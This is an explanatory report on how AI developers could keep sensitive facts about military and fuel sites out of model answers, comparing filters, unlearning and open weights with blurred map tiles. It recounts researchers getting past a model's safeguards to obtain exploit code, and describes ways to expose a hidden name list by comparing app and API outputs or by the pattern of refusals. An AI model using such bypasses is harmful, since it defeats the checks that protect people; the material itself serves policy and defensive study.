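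A filter usually scores each question or answer and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold set by the developer. With a lower threshold, the filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), researchers chose settings that refused at most 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in one set. On new prompts, the same settings refused 14.0 per cent of the harmless ones and let the model answer 2.8 per cent of the unsafe ones. Some of the harmless prompts were test questions written to look dangerous, so a filter should refuse a smaller share of harmless prompts in everyday use.

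Even a much better filter would mostly stop harmless questions, because harmful ones are so rare. Suppose that an AI system receives 100 million questions about locations, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the rest. It blocks

0.99 × 100 = 99 harmful questions and

0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000 harmless ones.

Only about one in 1,000 blocked questions is harmful. For half of the blocked questions to be harmful, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one in a million harmless questions.

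A second, slower check of the blocked questions would help considerably. If it released 99 per cent of the harmless ones and kept 99 per cent of the harmful ones, about 98 harmful and 1,000 harmless questions would remain blocked. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both block questions because they contain the word "depot", for example, the second will release far fewer harmless ones.

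A mask, by contrast, affects only what is inside its outline. When Microsoft blurred a barracks on Bing, users could still see the next town. But inside the outline, a mask is much cruder than a filter because it blocks every viewer. If a million people look at a masked base and ten of them mean harm, the other 999,990 can't see it either, whereas the filter in the example stops only one harmless question in a thousand.

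The filter's mistakes are harder to predict, though. They would mostly affect people whose questions resemble an attacker's, such as a fire officer planning for an accident or a resident who wants to know how far the tanks are from the house. People whose questions the filter blocks may not know whether the subject, the wording or a fault was the reason, whereas anyone who sees a blur on a map knows which area is missing and can look elsewhere.

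A filter also has to work on each new request, whereas a blurred tile looks the same to every visitor. A user may phrase a question about a depot in another language, or ask for something that reveals the answer indirectly.

### Blocking sources

Blocking a page is the closest of these methods to masking, but it is not always precise. If the library's website stores a year of planning applications in one file, blocking the drawing of Brackmoor's pipes also blocks every other application from that year. The developer could remove only the drawing from what its system reads, but it would then need a filter to find the drawing.

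The developer also has to look for copies inside its own system. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists several places where removed information can survive, including search indexes, temporary copies that speed up later answers, and notes that an AI system keeps from earlier conversations. An agent that summarised the drawing might still use its summary after the developer blocked the original. Xu and colleagues therefore treat stopping an answer, deleting a record and ending the record's influence as separate results that need separate tests.

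Search engines have handled requests in a similar way for years. Bogen and colleagues recount that in 2019 the EU's highest court required Google, when someone asked, to drop links from the results of a search for their name on its versions for EU countries, but not worldwide. Google did not have to delete the underlying information. This is a closer precedent for AI than Bing's masks because a search engine, like an AI system with retrieval, answers questions using other people's pages, and the company can control which pages it uses.

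The precedent does not cover documents that users supply. Someone who has saved the drawing can upload it, and then only a refusal or a filter could stop the model from explaining it.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace the weights, and every later question goes to the new version. Microsoft has much the same control over its map tiles. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) contrasts such models with those whose weights are public, where a correction works only if users choose to install it.

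Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete copy on their own computer. The copy runs without contacting the developer, who cannot delete it and may not know it exists. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI removed the file from its page, those copies would remain.

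Most of the methods in the table become ineffective after such a release. Users can run the model without the developer's filters and connect it to any source they like. They can also train away its refusals, and thousands of altered models without safeguards are already available. Data filtering lasts longer, because users have to supply the missing knowledge themselves.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made removed knowledge even harder to restore. They filtered the data and also interrupted ordinary training with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. Restoring that knowledge to a model with a billion weights took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But the developer has to do all of this before release. If the army opens a new base a year later, a request from the ministry to hide it won't affect copies already downloaded.

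Map companies have a similar problem with saved copies. The insurgents in Basra could keep their printed pictures after Google changed its map, and Planet's customers kept whatever they had downloaded before the restrictions. For a single site, a saved picture may even be more dangerous than a model, because it shows the exact layout of a barracks, while a model may contain little more than the barracks' name and town.

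A saved picture shows a site on one day and becomes less useful as the site changes. Downloaded model weights also contain facts that go out of date, but their owner can give the model a new photograph, or new documents to combine. Its answers may therefore concern a site that did not exist when the developer released the model.

Releasing a corrected version of a model can draw attention to what the developer took out. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* examines cases in which people have access to a model both before and after its developer retrains it without certain data. Comparing the two versions can expose the removed data, even though retraining is the most thorough form of removal. Similarly, someone can find masked sites by comparing an old map with a newly masked one.

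The fifth premise therefore holds best for retrieval, and only while the developer runs the system itself. When a model recalls a fact, the developer can change the weights, but it cannot be sure that this removes the fact or that it removes nothing else. When a model works out a new answer, the developer can rely only on refusals and filters.

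## Requests already made to AI companies

OpenAI has already used a filter to keep particular names out of ChatGPT's answers. Around the beginning of December 2024, users noticed that the chatbot would not print "David Mayer". According to 404 Media, anyone who typed the name, even in the middle of a conversation, got the messages "I'm unable to produce a response" and "There was an error generating a response", and then the chat ended. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left caused the same error. Since that request contained the name only in reverse, the filter was probably checking ChatGPT's answers as well as users' questions.

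### The names ChatGPT would not print

Willison (2024), a software developer, listed five other names that caused the error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He noted that many of the people named had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. ChatGPT produced lurid false stories about Hood, an Australian mayor, in March 2023, and he settled with OpenAI out of court.

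The link to a complaint is less certain for some of the others. Mind Matters notes that Zittrain is a legal expert who has often spoken about the "right to be forgotten", and that Scorza is on the board of Italy's data protection authority. Both would have known how to request a restriction, but this does not prove that they did.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. In another statement, it said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It declined to comment on whether the error was related to a deletion request. But by calling this block a mistake, OpenAI implied that the other names were on the list deliberately. To keep such a list private, a company has to refuse to comment on every name, including those blocked by mistake.

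The errors revealed the list in the same way that Yandex's blurred patches revealed military sites. Users could try any name and would easily notice if the chat suddenly ended. Willison also noted that the block did not affect OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. This suggests that the names were still in the models' weights and that OpenAI had put the filter only in its own apps. Someone could therefore have sent the same names to an OpenAI app and the API, and kept those that only the API would print. At five seconds per name, checking 10,000 names would take about 14 hours.

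The filter also affected people unconnected to any complaint. An article in the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. A name can belong to hundreds of people, whereas a polygon on a map covers one piece of ground, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the filter was for. A filter for "Brackmoor" could likewise block questions about a village of that name.

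### European complaints about false answers

Most people who complain about ChatGPT's statements want it to stop saying false things about them. A name filter blocks true statements along with the false ones. That would satisfy a ministry that wants a depot's valve hidden, but not someone who wants ChatGPT to give their correct date of birth.

The General Data Protection Regulation lets Europeans make companies correct wrong information about them. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint in Austria for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. OpenAI had told him it could not stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI's argument that factual accuracy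 in language models "remains an area of active research".

A year later, noyb (2025) took a much more serious case to the Norwegian authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crimes, but his home town and the number of his sons were correct. When he complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and train its model further until it gave accurate results about Holmen.

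By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT no longer produced this story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributed the change to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. If so, searching had corrected the answer without anyone removing the falsehood from the model's weights, and the falsehood might return when ChatGPT answers without searching. The article also reports that in Schrems's case OpenAI had said it could block certain prompts but not correct the date.

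A taskforce of European data protection authorities examined the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers in 2024. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes the taskforce as saying that OpenAI's measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". This view was preliminary, and no fine for inaccurate answers followed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the authorities had issued only one final decision about the period when ChatGPT was launched, an Italian fine of 15 million euros.

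The alleged violations behind that decision included an unreported data breach, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy and the lack of age checks, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The decision was not about false answers either. The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it based its reasoning almost entirely on one procedural point. The ruling therefore did not settle whether a developer must correct or remove a false statement that its model makes. Holmen's complaint moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that the Commission was still handling the complaint in October 2026, 19 months after it was filed.

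Regulators have achieved more through pressure than through final decisions. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI responded within weeks by adding a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. It later promised Canada's privacy commissioners that it would explain more clearly how users can dispute ChatGPT's accuracy, as Dataconomy reports. It also agreed to keep its models from sharing information about the underage relatives of public figures. Because this promise covers a category of people, families don't have to put their children on a list, but the system has to identify who belongs to that category.

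A ministry could rarely use these privacy rules to protect a site. German authorities treated a photograph of a house as personal data because the address could be used to identify its residents or owners. The position of a valve at a fuel depot is not information about a person, so the ministry would need another legal basis or the company's agreement.

### Warning signs for nuclear weapons

The US government has given the AI company Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024, and for a year NNSA staff tested in a secure environment whether they could get dangerous answers from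 the company's Claude models. The agency then gave Anthropic the list, which it had prepared at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it.

Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier. A major difficulty, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), is that a legitimate nuclear researcher and someone who wants to build a bomb may ask similar questions. The two organisations also could not freely share the material they needed for a test, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

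They worked around this by testing the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds more from them, ran these through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the test. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right.

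These figures also reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmless. If *h* is the harmful share, then the missed harmful prompts account for all of the errors:

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73.

Only about a quarter of the prompts were therefore harmless. If there were 300 prompts in total, about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would flag none of 80 with a probability of

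0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09.

A perfect result on so few prompts is encouraging, but it can't establish that false alarms would be rare among millions of real conversations.

Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A further check, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately suspicious prompts and did not know it was running. The company described this use as monitoring, so a flag did not necessarily stop a user from receiving an answer.

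Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a good objection where an attacker needs one secret fact, such as the position of a valve that appears in no public document, but it is weaker where a model can help someone combine public facts, as Morland did for *The Progressive*.

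Unlike a list of polygons, a list of indicators could leak without revealing where the government's sensitive sites are, though it would still reveal what worries the government. An indicator might describe someone asking how to shut down a depot's fire pumps, without naming any depot. Such an indicator would also cover depots that aren't on any list, which polygons cannot do.

Indicators are less exact than polygons on a map, because two experts may disagree about whether a conversation fits an indicator, while anyone can check whether a pixel lies inside a polygon. Indicators also work poorly when the subject is ordinary and only the place is sensitive. "How do I get to the gate?" is harmless at a football ground but might not be at a missile base, and a description of suspicious questions can't distinguish the two without a list of bases.

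After a missile hits a base, many people will suddenly ask about it, including reporters and relatives of the soldiers. The false alarms about the Middle East also suggest that a classifier for questions about attacks on bases would probably make the most mistakes at that time, when these people most need an answer.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two entire models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted partners received Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either one.

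Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor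 weaknesses that were already known.

Anthropic mainly argued that Fable 5 added little to what other models could already do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back, but outsiders can repeat this kind of test, whereas they could not check the government's unpublished evidence.

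Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organisations. A narrow filter was enough to bring back Fable 5, which fits both Anthropic's claim that the problem was small and Sacks's claim that officials had wanted a fix from the start.

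The withdrawal resembled Microsoft's decision about Streetside in that both companies switched off much more than anyone had complained about, because Microsoft could not quickly tell which houses had faulty blurs and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. But Microsoft withdrew its pictures without an order from any authority, after householders objected to how it had carried out their requests. Anthropic was responding to an order from the Commerce Department, which was worried about what Fable 5 could do with software that a user supplied. Anthropic had no stored picture or document that it could have removed instead.

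The legal grounds were also unusual. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to nearly all foreigners. The public could examine these grounds only because Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

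Answering a foreigner's question probably does not count as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein also considers whether some answers are themselves controlled "technology" because they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. If so, the government could restrict those kinds of answer, but this would not help a ministry with Brackmoor, because the position of a valve is hardly information for developing or using a controlled item.

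### What governments can ask of a developer

The dispute over Fable 5 led Anthropic to promise the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. These commitments let officials test a model and say that a safeguard is too weak, but they include no procedure for asking that Claude withhold facts about a named site.

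Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Its four criteria are how far the method takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models; how many kinds of attack it helps with; how much effort an attack still takes; and how easily someone could learn the method. A developer could apply similar criteria to a fact that a ministry wants hidden. The position of Brackmoor's valve would score high on the first criterion if no other source showed it, but low on the second because it helps with an attack on only one depot.

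The government has also restricted who may use a model. A letter quoted by Tech Policy Press allowed organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. This is managed access, like Planet's arrangement for satellite pictures, but it applies to everything the model can do. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers in June, after a request from the administration.

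A presidential order that month had set up a framework for vetting advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic turned the framework into a form of licensing that is voluntary "in name only". According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell whether it allowed officials to ask for more than tests and delays.

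### A request about one depot

Suppose the energy ministry wants an AI developer to protect Brackmoor. The ministry would have to identify itself, give its reasons and name someone who can hear objections, as it should with a map company. It would also have to describe the sensitive information in much more detail than a polygon on a map provides.

| What the ministry supplies | Example for Brackmoor | What the developer can do with it |
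|---|---|---|
| Outline, names and spellings | The depot, but not the village or its football club | Set up filters on questions and answers |
| Kinds of fact to withhold | Positions of valves, guards' hours | Adjust the filters and train the next model to refuse |
| Facts to leave available | The depot's existence, the plan to enlarge it | Test whether the filters block too much |
| Known copies | The web address of the library's drawing | Stop the system from fetching the page |
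| People who still need the facts | The fire brigade | Give their accounts wider access |
| End date | One year after the request | Remove the restrictions unless the ministry renews them |

Without stating where the valve is, the ministry can ask the developer to block any statement about the position of a valve at Brackmoor. Because this covers wrong statements as well as right ones, a refusal does not confirm a guess. The list of known copies is more dangerous, because anyone who stole the request could open the library's drawing and find the valve. The ministry should get the library to take the drawing down before sending the request. The developer would still need the drawing's address to delete any copy in its own search index.

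The developer should apply the restriction to its API as well as its own apps, because otherwise anyone could compare the two, as they could with the names in ChatGPT. It should also cover older models that are still available. For example, when Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so if the restriction covered only Fable 5, Opus 4.8 might still describe the valve.

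Even a developer that does all this can restrict only the systems it runs, so the ministry would have to send separate requests to other developers. The filter would also need pictures of the tanks from several sides to recognise the depot in a photograph, such as a driver's picture of the sunset, and the ministry may not want to hand those over.

### Testing compliance without publishing the list

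A ministry cannot check an AI system with a single question, because the answer may vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose that the system reveals the valve in one of every 50 answers. Someone who asks 20 times will see no leak with a probability of

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Bringing this down to 5 per cent takes about 150 attempts. The tester would also need to vary the questions, for example by using other languages, uploading photographs and asking for directions from the gate.

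An independent tester with security clearance could do this from ordinary accounts, so that the developer could not treat the test questions differently. The tester would ask the same things about many depots, most of them not on the list, so that someone who later saw the questions could not tell which depots the ministry had named. The tester could publish only totals, such as the share of restricted facts the system revealed and the share of harmless questions it refused.

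Part of the procedure could be tested without real secrets by using invented material, like the NNSA's invented conversations. A tester could make up a depot, put a drawing of it in a private copy of the search index and ask the developer to protect it. The tester would then see how long the developer took, whether the system still opened the drawing and whether it blocked questions about a real village nearby. The test could not show whether the model had learned facts about a real depot during training, because the invented one would not have been in the training data.

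Scrambling the names on the list may not protect them if the list is stolen. The developer could store only a "hash" of each name, a fixed string of characters calculated from it, and compare this with the hashes of names in users' questions. But a country has a limited number of fuel depots, so a thief who knew how the developer calculated the hashes could hash the names of all 2,000 depots and look for matches, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this only as long as the thief does not have the key.

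The system's answers can still reveal the list. If it refuses to discuss valves at only 20 of 2,000 depots, someone can identify those 20 by asking about every depot. The developer can prevent this by making the system refuse such questions about all the depots, but engineers and fire officers at the other 1,980 would then have to get their answers elsewhere.
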